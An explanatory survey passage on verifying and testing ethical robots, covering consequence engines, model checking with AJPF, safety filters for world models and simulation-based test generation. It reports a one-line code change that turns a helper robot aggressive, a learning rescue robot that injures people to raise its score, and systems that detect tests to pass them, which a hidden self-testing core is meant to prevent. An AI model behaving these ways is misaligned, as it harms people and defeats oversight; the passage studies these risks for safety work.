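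The sizes of the scores matter only when several people are affected. With one person, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same choice, because only their order counts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilds the engine so that it can be checked mathematically, and adds up the scores of all the people affected. Two collisions (8) are then better than one fall (10), but three collisions (12) are worse, so the robot would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three. Winfield's team offered the numbers as examples and probably didn't have that trade-off in mind.

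The team ran the physical experiment with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead and swerved away from obstacles, but it couldn't detect the hole, which existed only in software. Every half second, A's engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations. The working version replaced the three scores with a sliding scale, on which a destination scored better the closer it was to A's goal and, if H was in danger, to H.

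On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and drove close enough to make H swerve away. This succeeded every time.

### Two people in danger

The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield describes the trial in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). In 33 runs, A rescued one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in about 9 per cent.

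A had enough time to save one of them even in the runs where it saved neither. Winfield saw on the videos that it failed because it would start towards one robot, then turn around when the engine detected danger to the other. In his word, it "dithers", and it lost the time it needed to rescue either. A succeeded in some runs because real robots never start from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment. With this noise, the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and A reached that one before the other could divert it. If the first rescue went quickly, A occasionally had time for another.

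The engine starts from scratch at each update. This helps when there is one person to save, because its predictions become more accurate as A gets closer. With two people, it probably made A dither more, because nothing committed A to a rescue it had already begun.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but few ethicists would object to finishing one rescue when the alternative is to complete none, so much of this failure looks like an ordinary control problem. The result also depended heavily on the choice of scenario, since a tester who had tried only the version with one person would have reported a perfect record.

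Robot A also relied heavily on outside help. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulations. A used its own sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range. The team had programmed the model of the arena in advance, so A couldn't have responded if the arena had changed.

### The humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield applied the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One NAO had a separate "Ethical Layer", and another played a human. The arena had two marked locations, one of them dangerous. The layer put the human's safety first, obedience to the human second and the robot's own safety last, following the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

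It calculated safety from the distance *d*, in metres, between the dangerous location and the place where the human or the robot would end up:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The value is close to 0 at the dangerous spot and approaches 1 further away. If an action would leave the human with a value of 0.75 or less, meaning within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the layer judged the action by the human's safety alone. Otherwise it considered the robot's safety and whether the robot was following orders.

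Four experiments tested the robot's order of priorities. Left to itself, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination for the safe one. When the human ordered it to the dangerous place, it went. When the human walked towards danger, the robot moved into their path, although this brought it closer to the danger than the human. When it had orders to go elsewhere while the human was walking towards danger, it stopped the human before carrying out the order.

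These results depend on the layer's very simple model of a person, in which the human walks in a straight line towards whichever location they are facing and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. The stand-in did exactly that, at about 3 centimetres per second, while the robot could move at 8. Overhead cameras again handled most of the perception.

Vanderelst and Winfield also tried to prevent needless switching by having their layer impose an action only if its value exceeded the next best by at least 0.2. This might have kept robot A from switching once it had begun a rescue. But if two people were in equal danger, the rule, taken literally, would impose neither rescue, because neither value would exceed the other by 0.2. None of the four experiments included two people.

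### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what will harm people can also use the prediction to harm them. In Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a NAO helps a human, again played by another NAO, to choose between two buttons. One button brings a reward and the other a penalty, and only the helper has the information about which is which. The helper predicts where the human is going, simulates five possible responses (wait, go to either button, or point to either button) and gives each a value *q*. The original program uses only the predicted benefit to the human, *q*ₕ. Changing one line gives three different robots:

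- Ethical: *q* = *q*ₕ. The robot waits if the human is heading for the right button and points to the right one if not.
- Competitive: *q* = *q*ₑ, the benefit to the robot itself. It goes to the winning button, whatever the human wants, and may block the way.
- Aggressive: *q* = −*q*ₕ. It points the human to the wrong button, and does nothing if the human is already heading there.

Vanderelst and Winfield say this is hardly surprising. They worry that an unscrupulous manufacturer, a user or technician with access to the settings, or a hacker might make the change, and they consider hacking the most serious risk. They doubt that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

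They concede that hackers can also attack robots that lack explicit ethics, but argue that turning those robots into weapons takes more work, whereas an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that are easy to reverse. This argument is plausible for a care robot but weaker for an armed drone, which already has software for finding and striking people. An attacker could delete the invented drone's 100-metre rule, and would gain little from a model of civilian harm.

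The result matters more for certification. An authority could test the ethical version for a year and approve it, but adding a single minus sign to the code would produce a robot to which none of the test results apply, even though it has the same sensors, the same predictions and nearly the same code. Approval therefore has to cover an exact version, and somebody has to confirm that the robot in the field is still running it.

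The exact version of a system includes its settings as well as its code. Arkin's design requires two people to authorise a change to the constraints that encode the laws of war, but it leaves the certainty thresholds to be set for each mission. De Sanctis and colleagues let users add or remove rules while the system is running, and present this as an advantage. It is convenient in a rehabilitation centre where patients' needs change, but each edit may create a rule set that nobody has tested.

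Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server and switch off its ethical component if the check fails. They don't expect either measure to stop a determined attacker. On an armed robot, switching off the ethical component would remove the restraint and leave the weapon working, so a robot that fails the check should lose its ability to fire instead.

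### A robot that keeps testing itself

If a robot can change after approval, one response is to keep testing it. Arnold and Scheutz propose this in *The “big red button” is too late* as an alternative to emergency stop buttons, which help only if someone notices the danger in time. Their main concern is a robot that learns as it works and gradually picks up bad behaviour. Their example is a rescue robot that is scored on how many wounded people it reports and learns to injure healthy people so that it can report them.

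One proposal is an "ethical core" that runs underneath the robot's main software, which can't detect or alter it. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated environment to the robot's current sensor readings. It then copies the robot's software and connects the copy to the simulation, while the original keeps running. The core puts the copy through generated scenarios that each have a correct response. If the copy passes, the core discards it. If the copy fails, the core stops both versions, and a simple backup controller brings the physical robot to a safe halt.

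The secrecy matters because a system that can recognise a test could behave well just to pass it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to do this in emissions tests. Testing a copy also means the robot keeps monitoring the real world and learns nothing from the test.

The scheme would probably catch the reversed minus sign, because the aggressive helper would mislead a simulated human as readily as a real one. It would not catch an attacker who also altered the core. It assumes that generating a moral problem together with its solution is much easier than solving one. That is true for injuring a healthy person to improve a score, but not for proportionality, where the people writing the scenarios would disagree about the solution.

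Arnold and Scheutz say that passing their proposed self-tests does not guarantee ethical behaviour, that the test scenarios must resemble the situations the robot will face, and that they have no method yet for harms that build up slowly or involve several agents. They still prefer verification, and propose self-testing for systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

### When the internal simulator is wrong

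A consequence engine and a self-testing core both depend on a simulator inside the robot, and that simulator may share the robot's mistakes. If the hypothetical drone's software has wrongly ruled out a person near the tank, none of its simulations will include that person, however many it runs.

Recent work on learned simulators supports this objection. Many robots now use a world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. They also use a safety filter, which overrides actions the model predicts will end badly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained such a model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car. They then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training.

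Two existing filters that look for signs of trouble both failed to prevent the car from crashing. The first, proposed in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), treats disagreement among several predictors as a warning, but on the slippery patch the predictors agreed and were all wrong. The second checks whether its own safety estimates are consistent. They were consistent for several steps because the filter had learned them all from the same faulty model.

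Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the sensors then measure. As the gap grows, the filter widens its margin and assumes the worst outcome within it. In the simulation, it steered the car away in time. They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the model late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best existing one. They note that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

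The method works only if the error shows up in the sensor readings before any harm is done. A car's sensors register a slide almost immediately, but the drone's sensors don't detect the man hidden under the tarpaulin before the munition lands, so its predictions would seem accurate until then.

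## Proving properties of the decision code

Winfield's team ran a robot past a hole 33 times and learned how it behaved in those runs. Model checking can cover every possible run, provided engineers can describe them all in a form a computer can search.

### A search through six states

Suppose the invented drone's decision program has three stages: searching, cleared to mark, and marked. It also stores one belief about the vehicle in view, namely whether a civilian is within 100 metres of it. Three stages and two values of the belief make six possible states. At each step the recognition software sends a fresh value of the belief, and then the program acts:

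- If it is searching and believes there is no civilian, it moves to "cleared". Otherwise it keeps searching.
- If it is cleared, it marks the vehicle.

The engineer wants to prove that the drone never marks a vehicle while it believes a civilian is near:

□ (B civilian → ¬mark)

Here B means "the drone believes". The model checker starts from "searching", tries both values of the belief at each step, and keeps a list of the states it reaches. After two steps it finds a violation in which the drone sees nobody and clears the vehicle, a civilian then walks up, and the program marks the vehicle anyway because it doesn't check the belief again. The checker prints this sequence, which engineers call a counterexample.

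The programmer adds a second check, so that a cleared drone goes back to searching if a civilian has appeared. The model checker now finds only four of the six states reachable, and "marked with a civilian near" is not one of them. Because it has examined every reachable state, this proves the property for this program. A tester would have found the original fault only by sending a civilian in during the single step between clearing and marking.

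Real programs have many more states. Each extra yes-or-no belief doubles the number, and a continuous quantity such as distance makes it infinite. Engineers therefore usually replace distances with categories such as "near" and "far". No method can prove or disprove such properties for every possible program, which is another reason to keep the program small and its number of states finite.

### Programs built from beliefs and plans

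A model checker can search either a simplified model of a program or the program itself. A simplified model may leave out the fault that matters. Checking the program itself avoids this problem but is typically much slower, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). Java Pathfinder checks Java programs directly by running them inside software that can back up and try every alternative path.

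An extension called Agent Java Pathfinder, or AJPF, handles a type of decision program known as a BDI agent, after "beliefs, desires, intentions". Besides its beliefs, which may be false, the program has desires, which are long-term goals, and intentions, which are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. One of the drone's plans might be:

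vehicle appears : believes the area is clear ← mark the vehicle

This layout puts the reasons for each action into the code, where a checker can refer to them. AJPF's notation for properties adds operators such as "the agent believes" to ordinary temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run before it runs, so the checking doesn't slow the robot down. It also suggests translating the proved properties into everyday language, so that people without training in logic can check that they match the requirements.

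### The consequence engine on a grid

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF in 2015 to check a rebuilt version of Winfield's consequence engine, which they reduced to two rules. "Model Applicable Actions" simulates every action open to the robot and attaches the predicted outcomes to each. "Evaluating Outcomes" then filters the actions, giving humans priority over the robot. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total score for the humans, then filters those by the robot's own score. The robot takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

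The physical arena has infinitely many positions, so the team replaced it with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can't reach its goal in a single move.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes they do. In some positions the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

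The team therefore tried a narrower property. They added signals for "this human is in danger" and "the robot has a safe path to this human", which had no effect on what the robot did, and proved:

□ ((B danger₁ ∧ B path₁) → □ ¬B fallen₁)

In words, whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never later believe that human 1 has fallen in. They proved the same for human 2.

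The two humans nevertheless faced very different risks. The team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never fell into the hole and human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

This doesn't contradict the proof for human 2. The property applies only when the robot has a safe path, and whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole was between the robot and human 2. An "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the property still held in those runs. Anyone who read only the two proofs might conclude that the robot protected both humans equally well.

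The robot's first move explains the difference. The robot could not detect danger until a human had moved, and by then it had gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, from which it could not reach human 2. Dennis and colleagues say the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the safe squares that were equally far from the hole. The figure's five decimal places are also misleading, because they come from the 50:50 moves that the team wrote into the model. The exact value is 23/32, the kind of fraction that a few such moves produce.

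On the grid, at least one human stayed out of the hole in every run, and both did in about 28 per cent of runs. In the physical trials, the figures were about 58 and 9 per cent. The grid robot could cross the whole grid in one step, so it never dithered between two people as the physical robot did. The humans on the grid also moved at random, whereas the physical stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole. The 71.9 per cent figure is therefore correct for the grid but can't be used to predict results in the physical arena.

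### Checking the engine alone

For their second check, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. AJPF explored them all and proved two main things:

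- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the robot in the hole too, or would put the human in the hole or in a collision.

This result is stronger than any from the grid because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the surroundings. No arrangement of people and holes could make the engine depart from its priorities.

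The engine's priorities are debatable. It puts humans strictly first, so it would drive the robot into a hole to avoid bumping gently into somebody. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their notation can't express an exception allowing minor harm to a person when that would save the robot from destruction. The proof doesn't cover the accuracy of the predictions either. An engine attached to a broken simulator that always predicted "everyone is safe" would pass the same check.

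The engine also evaluates one action at a time, so, as its designers note, it can't detect when a harmless move now may leave only bad options later. The robot's first move on the grid was one of these. Although every decision it made followed the rules, human 2 still fell in most of the time.

### Checking the robot's own code

The 2015 proofs concerned a Java copy of the engine, but the physical robots ran on Python. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote a NAO humanoid's ethical decisions as BDI rules in Python and built a translator that automatically converts these rules into a form AJPF can check. The rules keep the Asimov-based order of priorities from the earlier NAO experiments.

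AJPF supplied the program with every possible combination of answers to questions such as "is the human close to danger?" and "which of these two tasks leaves the human safer?" When the robot had two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week.

Some of the combinations that AJPF tried were impossible, such as task A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. The program chooses no task when it gets such answers, so AJPF quickly found a counterexample to the property that the robot eventually chooses a task. The team then added the assumption that the answers were consistent, and AJPF finished the three-task case, which had 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours for each of the three laws. Adding the third task had multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400.

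In the rescue trials, the physical robot compared five tasks, two from its ordinary controller and three from the ethical layer. Bremner and colleagues consider the three-task proof sufficient because the layer generates three tasks. The result probably extends to five, since the code compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF didn't verify this.

They also concede that the assumptions made for a proof are not guaranteed to hold. They informally proved the assumptions about consistent answers, and they recommend a monitor, a program that watches the robot in use and reacts if an assumption fails, because the robot is then operating under conditions that no one has verified.

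The proof did not cover the calculations behind the answers. AJPF took "task A leaves the human safer than task B" as an input and did not check the Python code that measures the distances. If a programmer mistakenly measured the 100 metres from the drone instead of from the target, a proof of this kind would miss the error.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

An earlier line of work ranks principles instead of outcomes. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent for an unmanned civilian aircraft. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air. If those plans run out or stop working, it gets new ones from a separate planner, each labelled with the principles it might violate, and chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans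 tie, it chooses the one with fewer violations.

In the case that the team verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules tell the agent to turn right, and it does, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans, with a higher number meaning a more serious violation:

| Plan | What it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | No collisions with aircraft (4) |
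| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), no collisions with objects on the ground (3), no collisions with aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base. The most serious violation involved in returning to base is no worse than the most serious one involved in landing, and returning involves fewer other violations. AJPF tried every order in which plans could succeed or fail, and let the intruder appear or vanish at any point. For each property, it explored only 54 states and took less than half a minute. The proof showed that whenever the agent's plan violates a principle, every plan it has not yet tried violates one that is at least as serious.

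Dennis, Fisher and colleagues present the fuller version of this work in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), where they say the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The qualification matters because the agent relies on the planner's labels. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the design calls on planning or learning software in exceptional circumstances, and that such software is hard to verify. If the planner overlooks a village under the flight path, the agent may choose to land there, and the proof will still be valid.

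The labels also leave out how likely or severe a violation is. A plan with a tiny chance of hitting another aircraft gets the same label as one almost certain to hit it.

The ranking can also be wrong, as it is in another of the earlier paper's cases. An aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks damage to the aircraft itself as the least serious violation and a collision with the manned aircraft as the most serious, and it reports that the agent turned left. But the code printed beside it lists the ranks in reverse. Under the paper's definition, an agent with that list would continue into the manned aircraft, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed listing. Even so, AJPF could prove that an agent follows the reversed ranking just as easily as the correct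 one.

Someone therefore has to check the ranking separately. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting values from stakeholders does not guarantee a correct system, and they call for a more systematic account of which ethical properties engineers should try to prove.

### Beliefs and facts

All these proofs concern what the program does with its beliefs. Fisher, who worked on most of them, told a 2015 workshop that verifying the agent establishes what a system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

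Knowing why a system acted as it did is still useful. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. An authority would want to treat the two differently. Similarly, if a verified drone marks a vehicle with a civilian nearby, investigators can rule out a decision to ignore the civilian and start with the sensors. This helps them fix the fault, but it doesn't protect the civilian.

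### When the context changes

A ranking that suits one situation may not suit another. The aircraft agent has a separate ranking for each phase of flight, and its designers assumed that they knew all the phases and that the aircraft would be in only one at a time. They point out that overlapping contexts can leave gaps in the rankings. Suppose that hitting a well is worse than damaging a fence under the drone's desert rules, and that hitting a power line is worse than damaging a fence under its town rules. At the edge of town both sets of rules apply, but neither specifies whether hitting the well or the power line is worse.

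*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher, 2021) attaches a condition to each part of the ethical rules that depends on context, and the system updates its rules when a condition becomes true. A model checker can then verify that certain key values hold in every context. Ghosh and Smith (2026) sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and use model checking to analyse what happens when the environment changes or several agents interact. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), they demonstrate this on an unmanned aircraft.

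Such methods extend a proof from one context to a list of contexts. The robot still has to identify which context it is in, and that belief can also be wrong. If the drone's map is ten years old and shows desert where a suburb now stands, the drone will behave as verified and apply the desert rules.

### Ranked values and learned components

The decision programs in these proofs are short and written by hand, whereas many newer systems rely on large neural networks. Drechsler and Plump propose Formal Raising, which would build checkable ethical properties into the training of language models instead of adding a filter afterwards. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. A short C program compares two actions by counting the properties each one violates at each priority level, starting from the highest, and selects the action with fewer violations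 at the first level where the counts differ.

In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. The truth would endanger a life and a lie would only violate truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie, although nobody has written an exception for attackers. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that it can't decide. Unlike a hidden tie-breaker, this report shows the designers where their rules are incomplete.

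For weapons, such ties would be common. The program records danger to life as yes or no, so a strike that endangers one civilian ties with a strike that endangers forty, if they are otherwise alike. The sample list of properties also makes non-discrimination a strict rule that overrides every numbered priority, including the protection of life, so the program would endanger somebody's life rather than use a discriminatory criterion. Drechsler and Plump's own example weighs discrimination only against a minor inconvenience, and they don't present the list as a universal ethical truth. Still, a reader can find this problem in a few minutes because the list is explicit, which would be very hard if the values were encoded in a neural network.

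The demonstration program compares actions that people have already labelled, and Drechsler and Plump do not report training a model this way. They say that any guarantee depends on the chosen specification and the model of the world, and that verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques. They recommend proving properties of the parts around the network, such as its interfaces and the calls it makes to other software.

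In a wider survey, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They report that researchers have several methods for proving that a trained network meets a specification, and a competition for the tools. But these methods don't scale well and can express only a limited range of properties, and nobody has worked out how to turn results about one network into guarantees about a whole system. The specification is also hard to write. A rule such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is difficult to specify because the network receives pixels, and no one has a formula that says which pixels make a pedestrian. The survey's roadmap puts certified systems that combine explicit reasoning with learned components more than 20 years away, although it grew out of a workshop in June 2024.

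### A small verified layer on the drone

Supporters of verification reply that a single proof doesn't have to cover the whole system. If engineers write the main decisions as explicit rules, as Luckcuck recommends, they can check those rules with a tool like AJPF. Luckcuck also gives separate methods for verifying other aspects of the system. Farrell and colleagues describe how to connect the parts. Engineers specify the assumptions about each part's inputs and what the part guarantees if those assumptions hold, and they can use a different method to check each part.

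For the invented drone, the argument would run as follows:

1. Tests suggest that the recognition software detects a civilian near a vehicle at least 99 times in 100.
2. A proof establishes that the decision code never marks a vehicle when it believes a civilian is near.
3. Therefore the drone marks at most one in 100 of the vehicles that have a civilian nearby.

This works well over the desert. In the town, where the software detects only 70 civilians in 100, step 1 is false and the drone still wrongly marks 7.5 vehicles in every 100. The proof in step 2 is valid in both places, but it only rules out wrongful marks caused by faulty decisions, and all the wrongful marks in this example come from the software failing to detect people.

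Engineers can improve the decision layer by giving it a stricter rule. BDI programs often treat a statement as false when they have no belief about it. The aircraft agent concludes that all is well unless it believes its brakes have failed. Similarly, the drone marked the vehicle near a person who scored 0.55 because it had not formed the belief that a civilian was there and so treated the area as clear. Engineers could instead require a positive belief that the area is clear, which the software would form only if no possible person scored above 0.2. They could then prove that the drone never marks a vehicle without that belief. With a score of 0.55, it would circle for another look.

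Suppose this change reduced the share of civilians that the drone misses in the town from 30 in 100 to 10 in 100. Wrongful marks would fall from 7.5 to 2.5 per 100 vehicles, though the drone would also leave more tanks unmarked. The proof would ensure that the drone always applied the stricter rule, but it can't establish the figure of 10 in 100, which has to come from tests in a town like the one where the drone will fly.

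A monitor could check some of the assumptions in flight, such as whether the camera image is less than a second old. It could not check the detection rate, because the drone has no record of the people it missed. Engineers could also add what Farrell and colleagues call a safety shell, a separate BDI agent that blocks unsafe actions by a learned controller. In one of their case studies, the safety system of a robot that inspects nuclear plants must be physically separate from its control system. The drone's shell would also need to be separate, with its own sensors, because a shell that used the same recognition software would miss the same people.

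## Building simulated worlds and choosing the test scenarios

To measure how often the drone overlooks a civilian, someone has to run the whole system, usually in a simulator. Bruzzone, Franzinetti and colleagues (2018), who build military simulations themselves, argue in *LAWS* that reviewing the code of a lethal autonomous weapon is "neither practical nor likely to be effective", so simulation is the only empirical approach left. That claim is too strong, since model checkers have found real faults in decision code. But the researchers are right that testers can try out a tank on a range by standing well back, and that this precaution is not enough with many autonomous weapons.

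### The parts of a test bench

A test bench is a simulator plus everything needed to run a test and judge it. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, built one for BERT2, a humanoid torso that hands a person the four legs of a table. The person asks for a leg, and the robot holds it out. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The bench has six parts:

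- A world model. The physics simulator Gazebo holds three-dimensional models of the robot, the table legs and the person's head and hand, and calculates how they move.
- Simulated sensors, which turn what happens in that world into readings for gaze, pressure, hand position and voice.
- The robot's actual control software, 264 statements of Python, which receives these readings as if they came from real sensors.
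- A simulated person, who follows a script such as "ask for a leg, wait up to 60 seconds for the robot's signal, move the head".
- Monitors, each of which checks one requirement during the run. One checks that the robot's joints stay below a speed limit.
- Logs of which lines of code ran and which monitors had anything to check.

A test bench for the invented drone would have the same parts, but it would simulate a street instead of a workshop, and its monitor would check whether the drone follows the 100-metre rule.

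The simulated people need the most thought. If civilians are scripted to walk to the market whatever happens, the test can't show that the drone's noise drives people to shelter beside the tank. Simulating civilians who react to the drone could show this, but the designers then have to guess how frightened people move, and the reliability of the test depends on how accurate that guess is.

When people disagree about the right answer, testers can base the pass-or-fail check on a comparison of two related runs, a method called metamorphic testing. If the drone doesn't mark the tank when a civilian is 90 metres from it, it also shouldn't mark the tank when the tester moves the civilian to 60 metres and changes nothing else. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates driving scenes from similar relations, which are chosen to capture essential moral values because there are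 no universal moral principles to test against. The comparison catches only inconsistency, so a drone that marked the tank in both scenes would pass.

### Simple and photorealistic simulators

Some simulators represent a person as a dot on a map, while others render skin, shadows and dust for a simulated camera. The simple ones run faster, and they can find serious faults. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their simulator updated each aircraft once a second, gave it noiseless sensors and assumed that pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. It still exposed a fault in which three aircraft, coordinating in pairs, received conflicting messages and all ended up with the same climb rate, so none of them got out of the others'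 way. (The developers already knew of the problem.)

A simplified simulator can also produce misleading failures. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly swerved up or down towards another. The simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that the real system gives pilots well before it issues an instruction, and those warnings make such swerves less likely.

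Other faults appear only when the simulator includes the relevant physics. In a second study, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), a simulated home-care robot sometimes collided with a small dog, fell over and could not get up, so it failed all its remaining tasks. A grid like the one Dennis and colleagues used for the consequence engine would not reveal this fault, because it does not model balance.

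For the drone, the choice might look like this:

| Fault | Simplest simulator likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The drone doesn't check again after clearing a vehicle, and a civilian walks up | Dots on a map |
| Two drones each wait for the other to check the street | Dots on a map, with delayed messages |
| A gust tilts the drone and throws off its distance estimate | Physics simulator |
| The software misses a person under an awning at dusk | Photorealistic camera and heat images |

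The last fault matters most for the drone, because all its wrongful marks in the town resulted from failing to detect people. It is also the fault for which the simulator's realism matters most, so developers usually test in stages. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a sequence of increasingly realistic tests, from simulation to the field.

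### Ten billion combinations

Suppose a tester describes each scene by ten factors, such as the time of day, the amount of dust, the number of civilians and their posture, and allows ten settings for each. That makes ten billion (10¹⁰) scenes. At one minute per run, a thousand computers running continuously would need 19 years to test them all. This count covers only choices made at the start of a run. If people can also change direction during the run, the number of possible runs multiplies at every step.

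The simplest approach is to pick scenes at random. If each kind of scene comes up as often in the tests as the drone would meet it in use, the tester can also estimate the drone's failure rate from the results. But random tests are poor at finding rare combinations. Suppose a fault needs one particular setting of each of three factors, and each factor has ten equally likely settings. The fault then appears in one scene in 1,000, and a thousand random tests would miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

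Combinatorial testing ensures that small combinations of settings appear in the tests. In its most common form, every setting of each factor occurs at least once with every setting of every other factor. With ten factors of ten settings each, any two factors have 100 pairs of settings, so the tester needs at least 100 tests. A standard construction covers the pairs for all ten factors in 121 tests, compared with ten billion tests for every full combination. But a fault may need three settings at once, such as a person lying down, under an awning, at dusk. Those three factors have 1,000 combinations, and 121 tests can include at most 121 of them. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 1,000 tests, and 1,331 are enough.

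### Measuring what the tests have covered

Testers use coverage measures to see what a set of tests has exercised. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that ran. It exposes untested code, but a high figure is weak evidence that the code is correct. Two runs, one with a civilian near the tank and one without, might execute every line of the drone's 100-metre rule even if the code measured the distance from the wrong place.

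Araiza-Illan and colleagues also counted how often the tests gave each monitor something to check, and recorded which combinations of human and robot behaviour occurred. The table task had 6,500 such combinations, which they merged into 14 groups. Counting the checks matters because a requirement that no test triggers will also show no violations. In one set of 160 random tests, only three triggered the rule that the robot must release the leg when the person is ready. The robot passed all three, so a report that listed only failures would have shown none for this rule.

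### Simulated people that generate tests

Random tests did badly here because a handover needs the right steps in the right order. Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore generated tests from a model in which the person, the sensors and the robot's code are all BDI agents, programs that choose plans according to their beliefs. Another agent gives the simulated person a set of beliefs, such as "I want three legs" or "I am bored". The agents then interact, and the person's actions become the outline for a test. A second stage fills in numbers, such as how far and at what angle the head moves.

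The person has 38 possible beliefs, which can be combined into 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, sets. The team tried choosing sets by hand, at random and by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats choices that earned it a reward. The reward was high when a set made the agents use most of their plans. All three methods reached the highest possible code coverage. Reinforcement learning took about three hours but needed much less manual work.

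The second study compared three ways of generating tests for a slightly modified version of the same robot: random generation, simulated agents and a model checker. Each produced 160 tests. A model checker can search a model for a run that fits a description, such as one in which the person asks for four legs, and that run then becomes a test. The table gives the number of failures and the number of tests in which the monitor had something to check.

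| Requirement | Random | Model checker | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide about the leg in time | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| Keep hold of it if the person is not ready | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only they exposed the third failure. That conclusion is based on two runs. On the last requirement, which protects the person's fingers, the random tests found far more failures than the other two methods combined. The researchers don't explain why, but the result is a good reason to include some random tests in any set, since tests in which people follow the intended procedure may never show what happens when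 somebody doesn't.

In both studies the program wrote each test before the simulation began. The simulated person could wait for a signal but couldn't change plans when something unexpected happened. Araiza-Illan and colleagues say the next step is to add that ability.

### Adaptive stress testing

Another approach treats testing as a contest. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls everything in the environment that could vary by chance, such as the wind or the movements of other people, and tries to make the system fail. Failure alone is too easy to arrange. A car can't avoid a driver who swerves into it at the last moment, and engineers learn little from that. The program therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure:

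maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), provided that the run ends in failure

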